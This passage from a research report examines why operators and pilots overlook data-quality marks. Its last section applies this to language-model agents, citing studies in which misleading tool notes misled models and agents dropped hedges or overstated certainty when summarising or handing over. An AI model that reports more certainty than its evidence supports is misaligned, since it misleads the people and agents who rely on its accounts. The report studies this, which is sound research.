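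| Sensors | Level shown | Inflow shown | Outflow shown | What the operator would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level, inflow and outflow | Rising 1 cm a minute | 5 m³ a minute, measured | 5 m³ a minute | The readings contradict each other, so a sensor is wrong |
| Level and outflow only | Rising 1 cm a minute | 6 m³ a minute, calculated | 5 m³ a minute | The tank is filling |

In the second row, the software calculates the inflow from the outflow and the change in level, so only two of the operator's three numbers are independent. The gauge's error therefore carries over to the inflow, and the two figures seem to confirm each other.

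Reising and Sanderson tested this effect in an experiment that the NRC describes. Four groups of 11 college students ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. Two groups used a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments, and two used an "ecological" display, which draws the relationships between measurements as shapes, such as a line joining inflow and outflow that tilts when they differ. With each display, one group had a full set of sensors, and the other had fewer sensors and saw some calculated values.

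The students had to diagnose faults, some in the sensors and some in the plant. The group with the ecological display and all the sensors did best and was the only one to diagnose at least half of the faults correctly. The group with the ecological display and fewer sensors did worst. A display that emphasises relationships can therefore help people find a bad sensor, but it can mislead them if it derives those relationships from the bad sensor's readings.

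Mixing the two kinds of fault makes this a better test than one with only sensor failures, where a student could score well by always blaming a sensor. However, it measured diagnosis rather than how quickly people noticed a fault, and the students had far less training than plant operators.

In an earlier study for the NRC, Moray and colleagues gave students and professional operators a display that joined readings from 35 sensors into a single curve. When one sensor failed, the curve became very hard to interpret, even though the plant was operating normally. On separate gauges, the other 34 readings would still have been usable. Two of the nine scenarios involved a failed or drifting instrument, but the researchers didn't analyse those two separately, so the study gives no detection rate.

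St-Cyr and Vicente studied noisy sensors, whose readings fluctuate randomly around the true value, rather than sensors that fail outright. In three experiments, each with 20 students, noise generally made it harder to control a simulated heating system, especially with the ecological display. But the ecological display may still have been the better one. In a later experiment, reported in *Ecological interface design and sensor noise* (St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente, 2013), people using such a display reached their targets faster at every noise level. These studies measured how well people controlled the system, not whether they noticed the noise.

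A correct response doesn't always mean that the operator has detected a failed sensor. The NRC illustrates this with the water level in the pressuriser, the vessel that keeps a reactor's coolant under pressure. The level either drops or stays normal, and the sensor either works or is stuck at a low, normal or high reading, which makes eight combinations. Four lead to a correct conclusion, but in two of those the sensor is broken and its reading happens to match the true level, as when it sticks low just as the level drops.

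### What the NRC asks of designers

The NRC sorts its display guidelines into four groups:

- *Monitoring the instruments*: operators should have an overview of the sensors, control software and data links, with more detail available. They should also be able to request a check without disturbing the plant.
- *Responding to changes*: alerts should reflect how urgently operators need to act. A system that can no longer do its job should set off an alarm, and the display should also show smaller problems, such as slow updates or the loss of a redundant part.
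- *Source and validity*: displays should show where a value came from and whether it passed its checks.
- *Backups*: a backup should be available, and the display should help operators recover from the failure or switch over.

The advice on lost redundancy would help with the three-gauge petrol tank, where an average marked good hid the loss of one gauge.

The NRC also describes a way to find dangerous sensor failures before a plant opens. Engineers use a simulator to record what the displays show during the most serious accidents and when various sensors fail. If a sensor failure looks like an accident, operators could mistake it for one, so the designers should add a way to tell them apart. A modern control room has too many displays to compare them all, so the NRC suggests concentrating on the ones that matter most for safety.

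The experiments support some of this advice better than the rest. Reising and Sanderson's results suggest that calculated values can mislead people, which is a reason to label those values. But Reising and Sanderson varied the sensors, not the labels, so we can only infer that labels would help.

### Pilots who lost their attitude indicator

Aviation studies come closer to testing the effect of a warning. A pilot in cloud relies on the attitude indicator, which shows whether the wings are level and the nose is up or down. In many small aircraft, a vacuum pump draws air through the instrument to spin its gyroscope. If the pump fails, the gyroscope slows and the indicator gradually becomes wrong. A pilot who follows it can bank or dive without realising. According to AOPA's *In-Flight Emergencies*, most pilots have never practised recognising this slow failure, because instructors simulate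 it by covering the instrument. This teaches pilots to fly without the indicator, but not to notice that it has failed.

Pilots can detect the error by checking other instruments. For example, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, notes that they can compare the attitude indicator with the rate-of-turn indicator. If one shows a turn and the other shows level wings, something is probably wrong.

*General Aviation Pilot Performance Following Unannounced In-Flight Loss of Vacuum System* (Roy and Beringer, 2002) describes a test in which 41 volunteer pilots faced a vacuum failure in real aircraft. A hood and polarised screens hid the view outside, and an evaluator sat beside the pilot, ready to take over. The pilots thought the test was about their instrument-flying procedures. After a practice approach, the evaluator secretly cut the vacuum supply to the instruments during a climb, and the researchers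 timed how long the pilot took to say that something was wrong.

| Group | Pilots | What failed | Available warnings | Average time to report it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archer A | 12 | Attitude and heading | Vacuum gauge | 7.3 minutes |
| Archer B, after 30 minutes' practice on a training device | 5 | Attitude and heading | Vacuum gauge | 4.9 minutes |
| Archer C | 8 | Attitude and heading | Vacuum gauge and warning light | 7.9 minutes |
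| Bonanza A | 4 | Attitude | Gauge and warning light | 4.6 minutes |
| Bonanza B | 12 | Attitude and heading | Gauge, warning light and a flag on the heading instrument | 2.6 minutes |

The instruments in the Archer and the Bonanza, both single-engine aircraft, may fail at different speeds, so the times are comparable only within each type. Timing began when the evaluator cut the supply, so the seven minutes in the Archer include some time when the attitude indicator was still nearly right.

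Archer groups A and C had the same failure, but only group C had a warning light. Only one of the eight pilots in group C noticed the light, and on average the group detected the failure no faster than group A. Of the 25 Archer pilots, only one noticed the vacuum gauge when the failure began. The others looked at it only to confirm what they already suspected.

This poor result is for one small, dim light. The hood also narrowed the pilots' field of view, so they might have noticed the light more often on a normal flight. With only eight pilots, the true detection rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about half. Roy and Beringer mention an earlier simulator study in which a similar light was among the first signs pilots noticed.

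The flag in the Bonanza seems to have been more successful, because the group that had it reported a problem two minutes sooner. The difference is statistically significant, and Roy and Beringer say the flag "undoubtedly aided" the pilots. It probably did, but the two groups differed in other ways. Group B lost two instruments and group A one, so group B had more to notice. The heading instrument was electric, and AOPA writes that such instruments fail quickly, unlike a gyroscope that is running down. Some pilots may have reported the failed heading instrument before they knew that the attitude indicator was wrong.

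### What happened after pilots noticed

The evaluator had to take over from four of the 16 Bonanza pilots, and all four were in group B, even though that group recognised the failure fastest. Group B's pilots had also lost their heading instrument, so they had fewer instruments to fly by. The groups were too small to be sure that this led to the takeovers, because if the takeovers were unrelated to the group, all four would still fall in group B about 27% of the time.

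Pilots also found it hard to ignore an instrument that they knew had failed. Seven of the 25 Archer pilots covered the failed instruments. The rest left them in view and tended to keep looking at them, which was distracting. Pilots therefore have to keep disregarding a false reading if it stays on display after a warning.

Brou, Doane and colleagues (2007), in *Pilot Expertise and Instrument Failure*, told novice and expert pilots to expect an instrument failure in a flight simulator. When the attitude indicator began to fail, a warning in large letters appeared on the instrument panel and stayed there, so the pilots didn't have to detect the failure themselves. The NRC cites this study to support the point that detecting a failure is not necessarily enough to manage it.

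A working replacement seems to help more. Roy and Beringer summarise a 2001 experiment in which Beringer and Ball gave 60 pilots a similar failure in flight simulators. In a simulated Piper Malibu, 10 of the 12 pilots whose heading instrument also depended on the vacuum pump lost control, exceeded the aircraft's limits or would have hit the ground. The same was true of 3 of the 11 pilots with an electric heading instrument, which kept working. Chance would produce a gap that large in the same direction only about one time in 100. In a group with both the electric heading instrument and a backup attitude indicator, 8% of pilots had one of these outcomes.

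These results measure outcomes, so they don't show whether the extra instruments helped pilots notice the failure or only helped them fly afterwards. Another group in the same experiment flew a simulated Cessna 172 with a warning flag on the attitude indicator, and only one of those pilots lost control. But the simulated Cessna was more stable than the Malibu, so it was easier to keep level with or without a flag.

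In another study that the NRC describes, nuclear crews in training coped well with a failure that was obvious and left them a familiar alternative. They lost the computer system that guided them through emergency procedures and checked data quality. They went back to paper and conventional displays, so a job that one person had done now took three. The failure came early in the scenario, and the crews were still new to the computer system. A crew that had used it for years might have found the change harder.

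### How much does a warning add?

The best available estimates of the time a warning saves range from none to about two minutes. The light in the Archer saved no measurable time. The flag in the Bonanza saved at most two minutes, assuming it caused the whole difference between the groups. Neither estimate can be applied to a control room, where operators watch hundreds of values and a stale reading may look normal.

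Position may explain part of the difference between the light and the flag. The flag was on an instrument the pilots had to keep reading, and the light was elsewhere on the panel. Roy and Beringer therefore recommend conspicuous warnings close to the main instruments, and flags on the attitude indicators themselves. But operators can still miss a well-placed mark, as the Royal Majesty's officers missed the letters on the same small screen from which they copied the ship's position.

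Unlike a contradiction between readings, a flag identifies the faulty instrument. But a contradiction can reveal faults that trigger no flag because the designers didn't anticipate them. This is a reason to have both a flag and a second instrument with its own sensor and power supply.

The evidence is thinner in air traffic control and trading. Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017) had 16 people supervise automated advice on keeping simulated aircraft apart. They studied whether a graphical display could help people diagnose faults in the advice, which can result from errors in the positions that aircraft broadcast. The study tested reasoning from inconsistent data, not noticing a quality mark. No published experiment appears to have counted how many controllers notice that a symbol is coasting, or how many traders notice that a price is marked suspect.

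In a simple direct test, researchers would give all pilots the same aircraft and the same failure, show half of them a flag on the attitude indicator, and record who noticed the failure within a fixed time. If the flag raised detection from 50% to 80%, they would need about 40 pilots in each group to have a good chance of showing the effect. Roy and Beringer's groups had 12 and 8 pilots. The flag should also appear on some flights while the instrument is working, because a pilot who has seen false warnings may respond differently to a real one.

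## Why do trained people overlook marks they understand?

The Royal Majesty's officers knew what "SOL" and "DR" meant, and the pilots in NASA's study had heard twice how old their radar images were. People can overlook a mark they understand for at least four reasons. They may not see it appear, they may be too busy to work out what it implies, they may leave the checking to an automated system, or they may have learned that it is usually a false alarm. Most of the experiments behind these explanations used students and simple simulations, and only some involved data-quality marks.

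### Changes that nobody sees

Change blindness is the failure to notice a visible change, typically because it happens during a blink, a glance away or some other interruption. A change normally attracts attention because something on the screen flickers or moves. Someone who was looking elsewhere misses that movement and has to compare the screen with a memory of it, and people remember few of the details.

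*Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events* (DiVita, Obermayer and colleagues, 2004) tested this on a naval combat display with eight objects. On nearly a third of trials, participants needed two or more attempts to pick the object that had changed. On 15% of trials, they picked three wrong objects and then did no better than guessing. Guessing from the start would have required a second attempt on seven out of eight trials, so participants did see most of the changes. But the display had only eight objects, while a grid operator's screen has hundreds of values.

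People can miss a change even when only one symbol on a display is changing. Durlach and Chen (2003), in *Visual Change Detection in Digital Military Displays*, asked 18 students to watch a map on a real US Army command display and report any change. The map never showed more than two symbols, and one of them always stayed the same. The students noticed every time a symbol appeared or disappeared, and they noticed nearly all colour changes, but they missed about a quarter of the changes to the drawing that showed the type of vehicle. When the old and new drawings were most alike, they noticed only 53% of the changes.

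The students also had to do small tasks in windows that covered part of the map. They noticed only about half of the symbol changes that occurred just as one of these tasks ended. They did better on the same changes without the extra task.

The closest thing to a quality mark in this experiment was a small counter of urgent messages. The students noticed about 90% of the increases in the counter but took almost 8 seconds on average to do so, compared with 1.5 to 3.5 seconds for changes on the map. They were slower to notice changes to red symbols in the middle of the map, probably because the map had red text and lines there.

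Changes are even harder to notice when several happen at once. *Detection of icon appearance and disappearance on a digital situation awareness display* reports a later experiment with a military map. People noticed a change 79.6% of the time when it happened alone and 69.3% when two others accompanied it. They noticed all three only 37% of the time. A failed communications link could likewise cause many values to be marked at once.

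Durlach and Chen's students were new to the display, and some of the changes, such as a friendly unit turning into an enemy, would never happen in practice. Experienced operators might do better because they know which changes matter. But the students' main job was to look for changes, while an operator has other work. St. John and Smallman (2006), in *Getting Back Up to Speed*, summarise experiments on monitoring aircraft in which people without special aids missed up to 48% of the significant changes during interruptions of 30 or 120 seconds. They missed 30% even when watching in real time.

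However, these experiments measured whether people noticed an event, whereas a quality mark usually stays on the screen, so an operator who misses its appearance can still see it later. Change blindness can explain why the Royal Majesty's officers missed the switch to dead reckoning, but not why they missed "SOL" and "DR" during the hourly plots that followed. Inattentional blindness, a related effect in which people who concentrate on one thing can fail to see another in plain view, fits better. St. John and Smallman cite the video in which viewers counting basketball passes fail to notice a gorilla. An officer copying down coordinates may similarly see the digits but miss the marks.

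### Marks that take work to use

An operator who sees "stale" next to a tank level still has to work out the present level from the reading's age and the filling rate. The arithmetic is easy, but it competes for attention with the operator's other tasks. The pilots who stopped subtracting the time stamp from the clock cited this kind of effort as the reason.

Price and Shanks (2011), in *The Impact of Data Quality Tags on Decision-Making Outcomes and Process*, tested marks attached directly to data. They asked 62 postgraduate students to choose a flat from a database of 100. About half saw a traffic light for each type of information, such as rent or commuting time. The light for commuting time was red to show that the figures were inaccurate. The software ranked the flats by the types of information each student chose to include.

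Of the 33 students who saw the lights, 29 used commuting time anyway, and only one of those had misunderstood the red light. Only two students left commuting time out because of its poor data quality. The other two left it out because they didn't care about commuting time.

The lights still slowed decisions. When the software added up scores for all the selected information, the average decision took 6.4 minutes with the lights and 4.1 without them. With another ranking method, the increase was smaller and could have been due to chance. The lights made no statistically significant difference to which flat was the most popular or how many students chose it. But with the adding method, 12 of 15 students chose the most popular flat without the lights and 8 of 16 did with them, and in groups this small, a real difference of that size might not reach statistical significance.

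To find out where the extra time went, Price and Shanks asked another 13 people to think aloud while they chose. Those with the lights spent 29% of their time working out what the problem was and which information to use, compared with 16% for those without. Two participants repeatedly said they should not consider commuting time because it was unreliable, but then used it.

The students' reasons were often sensible. Some planned to visit the flat and could check the commute then. One said the figure was "all that was available", and others assumed it would not be far wrong. They couldn't test that assumption, because a red light didn't show how large the error might be. An operator looking at a last usable value is in much the same position, with a reason to doubt the value but no better number to use.

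This is also why the experiment doesn't fully show that effort makes people ignore marks. The students had no deadline and no second task, and they may have used the figures because they judged them good enough. Price and Shanks report that earlier studies agreed people use quality marks less when the task is complex or they have little experience, which fits the effort explanation. In one of those studies, Fisher, Chengalur-Smith and Ballou's *The Impact of Experience and Time on the Use of Data Quality*, professionals used the marks more than novices did. If experience makes the calculation easier, an expert should have more attention to spare for it. None of this shows how well a control-room operator would do during an emergency.

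### Leaving the check to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system didn't report it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the system's wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it. Complacency, which is closely related, means monitoring an automated system too little because it usually works.

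*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the main experiment, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press the right button when a gauge entered its red zone or their symbol passed a point on the map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always right.

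There were 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the six that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid therefore missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for the others, and followed 65% of the wrong instructions. They did this even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, estimating on average that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to make more errors of both kinds.

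But the aid also improved their overall score. Compared with the other group, they gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and lost about 6 on the 12 where it failed. Following the aid was worthwhile unless a mistake on those 12 events did nearly twice as much harm as a mistake on the others. Checking the gauges every time would have been better, but the tracking task demanded almost constant attention. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some rare faults, so an error doesn't by itself prove complacency.

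Professional pilots make similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the cockpit's alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots about five other signs of a fire. Virtually all of them shut down an engine, although they wrote in a questionnaire later in the same session that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

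Parasuraman and Manzey, in their 2010 review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explain complacency and automation bias largely through attention. They found complacency mainly when people had several tasks at once, and in experts as well as beginners. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to "over-reliance", a common label for such errors, because it can suggest the wrong cause and therefore the wrong correction. A person may trust the aid too much, have no time to check it, or check it and misread the evidence. The error looks the same in each case, but more training would not help a person who has no time to check.

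The students in Skitka's study had no quality marks, so the study is only indirect evidence about why people overlook them. The closest parallel is the autopilot's loud alarm on the Royal Majesty, which the crew may have relied on as the students relied on their aid.

### Marks that are usually false alarms

People also ignore warnings that have often turned out to be wrong, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. With quality marks, this can happen even when every mark is accurate. A stale mark on a tank that nobody is filling is correct, because the reading is old, but an operator who checks the tank will find the same level. After enough checks like that, the mark may seem pointless.

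Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance, which is acting on a warning, from reliance, which is acting as if all is well when there is no warning. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, because they give people reason to distrust a warning but not the absence of one, and missed faults should reduce only reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who tracked a moving ball with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of range in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no aid, and another had an alarm that was always right. A third group had an alarm that caught all 40 of these failures but also sounded on 32 of the other 40 trials. A fourth had an alarm that never sounded falsely but caught only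 8 of the failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

When the alarm correctly reported a failure, students with the perfect alarm responded in 0.41 seconds on average. Students whose alarm was often false took 1.69 seconds, longer than the 0.91 seconds for students with no alarm. They still responded to 93% of the true alarms, so they had not simply learned to ignore the alarm. They seem to have checked the gauge each time, and they rejected about two-thirds of the false alarms.

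False alarms also made the students rely less on the alarm's silence, contrary to the simple theory. This alarm never missed a failure, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge whenever it was silent. But even during silent periods, their tracking was worse than with the perfect alarm, so they apparently kept checking the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people lose trust in the whole system. Missed failures, as expected, reduced reliance on silence but did not slow the response to an alarm.

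The strongest evidence against the cry-wolf effect comes from real air traffic control. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 497 alerts from five control facilities, each warning that two aircraft might come too close, and 47% were false. But controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond late, and they often acted before the alert appeared.

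The false-alarm rate doesn't explain the difference between the two studies, since 44% of the alarms in the students' worst condition were false. One explanation is that controllers could already see the aircraft converging and did not depend on the alert. The radar records may also have been too coarse to show a delay like the students' 1.3 seconds, because radar positions update only every few seconds. The field study is good evidence that false alerts at this rate did not make controllers abandon the system, but weaker evidence about stale marks, which operators often cannot judge from the same screen.

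### When a check is worth its cost

Ignoring a mark can be reasonable if most marked values are correct. Suppose a system shows 1,000 values, 10 of which are wrong. If the mark appears on 9 of the wrong values and on 5% of the 990 correct ones, or about 50, then about 85% of the marked values are correct.

| | Marked | Unmarked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Correct | About 50 | About 940 | 990 |

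About 59 values are marked and 9 of them are wrong, so a marked value has only about a 15% chance of being wrong. The mark catches 90% of errors and appears on only 5% of correct values, but there are so many correct values that this 5% far outnumbers the errors.

If a check always reveals an error in time to prevent the loss, it pays when

probability of error × loss from acting on the error > cost of the check.

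If a value has a 15% chance of being wrong, checking it is worthwhile only when the error would cause a loss more than about 6.5 times the effort of the check. A five-minute phone call is worthwhile if a wrong value would waste more than about 33 minutes. An overflowing petrol tank would easily justify the call, but a figure in a monthly report that takes 20 minutes to correct would not. If checks find only half of the errors, the loss has to be 13 times the effort.

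Operators can use the same rule to decide when to trust an unmarked value. Only about one unmarked value in 940 is wrong, so checking one at random is worthwhile only if missing an error would be more than about 940 times as bad as spending the time to check. That can still be true of a reactor or a nearly full tank, so some values need an independent check even when unmarked.

The result depends much more on false marks than on missed errors:

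| System | Chance that a marked value is wrong | Loss needed to justify a check |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 15% | 6.5 times the cost |
| The mark catches all 10 errors | 17% | 6 times |
| The mark appears on 1% of correct values instead of 5% | 48% | 2.1 times |
| Only 1 value in 1,000 is wrong, with the original detection and false-mark rates | 1.8% | 57 times |

Catching the last error hardly changes how believable the mark is, although it could matter a great deal if that error is dangerous. Reducing the false marks to 1% triples the chance that a marked value is actually wrong. As the last row shows, operators have more reason to ignore the marks if engineers improve the instruments but leave the marking rule alone.

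Checking a marked value also keeps the operator from other work. Calling about all 59 marked values would take almost five hours and find nine errors, so an operator who skips most of those calls may be making good use of the time.

People may still dismiss marks they should heed. In Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), an early experiment on compliance and reliance, people didn't make the best use of warnings, whether or not the warnings were valid. The 15% is also an average over all marked values. An operator who gets used to dismissing marks on idle tanks may dismiss one on a tank that is filling, where an error is much more likely and would cause a much greater loss.

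### What a more conspicuous mark can fix

Making an overlooked mark larger or brighter helps if the person didn't see it. The other causes need different remedies, and an organisation can look for signs of each cause in a simulator.

| Why people overlook the mark | Sign of this cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| They do not see it | They respond correctly once somebody points it out | A clearer mark beside the value, and a list of recent changes |
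| Using it takes too much work | They can report the mark but not what it implies | A display that does the calculation |
| They leave the check to automation | They stop looking at other evidence when the aid is present | An independent comparison, or a block on acting without one |
| It is usually a false alarm | They check less, or more slowly, as false marks accumulate | Fewer false marks, and different limits for different uses |

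Even when people don't see a mark, making it brighter isn't always the best fix. St. John and Smallman argue that simple pop-up alerts do little for someone returning from an interruption. They propose a running record of changes, so the person can find the important ones without remembering the earlier screen. The record helps only with finding changes, and the person still has to interpret them.

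A busy operator often needs to know the consequence of a stale reading. A tank display could replace "stale" with "may have been full since 02:10", calculated from the last reading and the highest possible filling rate. If the display only made "stale" brighter, the operator would still have to calculate that time. The calculated time could be wrong if the software has the wrong filling rate, so the display would also need to show the last measured level and the time of that reading.

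Skitka tested several remedies for automation bias in a second experiment with 144 students. Some saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid, some were told in training that they must verify, and some worked in pairs. None of these measures significantly reduced errors of commission or omission. Students whose training explained the bias made fewer errors of commission, averaging 2.59 out of 6 compared with 3.84 after normal training, but the explanation had no effect on errors of omission. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is consistent with this, because students who had the bias explained to them still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

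"Verify" failed because it appeared beside right and wrong instructions alike. It gave the students no help in deciding which ones to check, and larger letters would not have changed that.

Where most marks are false alarms, a more conspicuous mark can make matters worse. In the example, it draws attention to all 59 marked values, 50 of which are fine. Dixon's students tracked less well because of such interruptions, and an operator could miss something else. Raising the limit at which a value counts as stale would reduce the interruptions, but a single higher limit would also delay the warning on a tank that is filling quickly. Engineers can avoid this by setting the limit according to how fast the value can change and how serious an error would be. An idle tank's reading can then be hours old without a mark, while a filling tank's reading gets one within minutes.

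## Which of these causes could affect a language-model agent?

The case for expecting agents to repeat operators' mistakes rests on three premises:

1. Trained people overlook marks they understand, for reasons that experiments can identify.
2. Some of those reasons come from the task, so they would affect any reader who had to do it.
3. An agent that reads tool results does the same kind of task. It receives a value and a mark from a source that is usually right, while it is trying to get something else done.

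The first premise has the most support. The other two are open to doubt because a language model lacks several of the human weaknesses that explain the errors.

### What a model does not share with an operator

An agent's software passes the model the full text of a tool result, so another window cannot cover the tank level, and the model cannot be looking elsewhere when a letter changes. The model also does not get tired on a night shift. NASA's pilots had to remember what their trainers had told them, but a developer can repeat a rule with every call, such as "request a new reading if this one is more than five minutes old".

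These objections rule out change blindness as a cause, but a model may still give parts of the text too much or too little weight, and their position can matter. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) tested seven small open models on evidence that pointed to opposite answers. The models were generally more accurate when the correct evidence came last. In one test, a forecasting tool contradicted the measurements, which were enough on their own to find the answer. Some models often scored close to zero when the measurements came first.

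Long sessions may have an effect a little like fatigue. *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on long-running agents, cites drops in accuracy of 13.9% to 85% as a model's input grows, even when the input still contains all the relevant information.

The rule for each call is the most practical objection, but the evidence on it is mixed. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to find security flaws in code using notes from an automatic code analyser. Some notes falsely stated that a safety check was present, and these lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. Instructions to treat such notes with suspicion did not reliably help, and the most promising one failed when the researchers repeated the test on new code. Verifying each note in a separate call raised one model's accuracy by 12 points, but a second model's gain was only half as large and could have been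 chance.

### Recognised but not used

A model can also receive and understand text that doesn't affect its decision. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models stories in which two observers disagreed. One observer had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked each model to name the observer with the better record. In a separate request, they asked it to choose between the two reports, and they measured how much its choices changed when they swapped the records.

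| Model | Named the better observer | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |

The rest of the evidence was equally good on both sides, so the better record should have decided the matter. Qwen3.8-27B recognised the better record almost every time but never used it. Price and Shanks's students similarly understood the red light but used the commuting times anyway. GPT-6 Sol always followed the better record, however, so not all language models ignore such information. The test is indirect evidence about quality marks, because it concerned a source's history rather than a flag on one reading.

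Zhang and colleagues then tried to make three Qwen models use the records. Restating the relevant facts raised the effect of the swap from 1 point to about 26 in one model and from 5 to 14 in another. When the researchers organised the facts and added a general rule for weighing evidence, the effect reached about 65 points in both. The smallest model hardly responded. A rule can therefore work well, but a developer has to test it on the model that will use it. Liu and Gao's instructions may have done worse because checking a claim against the code is more work for the model than the comparison a weighting rule requires.

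A quality mark also takes some work to use, for an agent as for an operator. An agent planning deliveries needs to know how full the tank is, and it can take "7.2 m" as the answer. Current models can easily work out the present level from a stale reading when asked, but nobody asks for that in the delivery task, so the agent has to notice the need itself.

Training may teach a model to trust its tools, just as operators learn to trust instruments that nearly always work. According to the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), developers typically train agents in stable, well-controlled environments, while real tools fail or return incomplete results. Such training may become less common. The LongCat model's developers added tool faults to its training, and *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) reports that training with faults improved agents' results with both faulty and sound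 tools.

### Where agents are worse placed than operators

An operator who doubts a gauge can send somebody to look at the tank. An agent can usually check the tank only through its tools, and two tools that read the same database are no more independent than the Royal Majesty's two position calculations. But an agent can make a second call quickly. For a marked value like those in the earlier example, a five-second tool call is worth making when an error would waste more than about 33 seconds, whereas the threshold for the operator's phone call is about 33 minutes. An agent therefore has less reason than a busy operator to skip the check when an independent source exists.

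Agents also rewrite what they read, and they easily lose expressions of doubt when they do. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a news article through chains of 100 AI agents, each told to share the important parts with the next. The city's name survived in every chain, but hedges, such as a statement that a budget was "likely" to increase, had a half-life of one step. In a second test, texts that ranged from very tentative to very assertive all ended up moderately confident, so overconfident claims became weaker while tentative ones became stronger. If an agent describes both reliable and doubtful values as "fairly sure", the next agent cannot tell which ones to check.

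Other rewriting tasks do show a bias towards certainty. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, found that most of the models they tested were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty of a text as to lower it. A Claude 4.5 model raised the certainty of 20% of sentences from radiology reports after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents mostly hand over decisions, such as tool calls or search queries, which have no place to record the uncertainty behind them. An agent that hesitated between two tanks therefore sends the same command as one that was sure. A similar loss happens within a single agent during compaction, when software replaces a long history with a summary. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) notes that the agent then cannot distinguish a plan written by the summarising model from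 a fact established by the environment.

Using several agents may add little protection, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of N forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, together they are worth

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Changing supplier may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models from three companies, which by the same formula makes the three worth about 1.2. These figures come from questions about future events, where one surprise can make every forecaster wrong, so they probably overstate how alike models are in reading a quality mark. On the other hand, agents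 that all read the same faulty tool result share that error before they start.

### Six predictions

If the analogy holds, it should predict how agents behave. Most of the human findings behind the predictions come from the accidents and experiments already described, but one comes from research on news. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that attaching warnings to some false headlines made the headlines without warnings seem more accurate. They attribute this to people assuming that false stories without warnings have passed a check.

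| Prediction | Human finding | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Supplying a mark is not enough for an agent to use it | Most of Price and Shanks's students used commuting times marked as inaccurate | Given only a plain mark, agents act on it nearly every time the possible loss justifies it |
| 2. A stated age works better than a timestamp | Hua's students picked the newer image more reliably with a stated age than with clock times | Agents that know the current time do equally well with either |
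| 3. A stated consequence works better than an age | NASA's pilots who allowed for the delay mostly misjudged how far the storm had moved | "May have been full since 02:10" changes no more decisions than "40 minutes old" |
| 4. Frequent false marks lead agents to disregard true ones | Dixon's students responded more slowly to true alarms when many others were false | Agents respond to true marks equally often however many false ones they have met |
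| 5. Marks disappear in summaries and handovers | On the Marco Polo, the outgoing officer assumed that his replacement understood the fault | Marks survive as often as the values they belong to |
| 6. Where some values carry marks, agents trust unmarked faults more | False headlines without a warning seemed more accurate when others had one | Agents check an unmarked wrong value equally often whether or not other values carry marks |

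A correct prediction would not prove that agents and people fail for the same reason. An agent might ignore a mark because such marks were rare in its training data, while an operator might ignore it because a ringing phone distracted them. Finding that the same remedy works for both would be stronger evidence for the analogy.

The advantage of a stated age depends most on a human limit. Pilots disliked subtracting clock times while flying, but subtraction is easy for a model. The prediction might still hold for agents because they have no clock unless their software supplies the time. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) reports that agents misjudge the passage of time when deciding whether to call a tool again. In a long session, though, a timestamp could even work better than a stated age, because it stays correct when the agent rereads it. If a tool result gives a reading's age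 as 40 minutes, it will still show 40 minutes half an hour later, when the reading is 70 minutes old.

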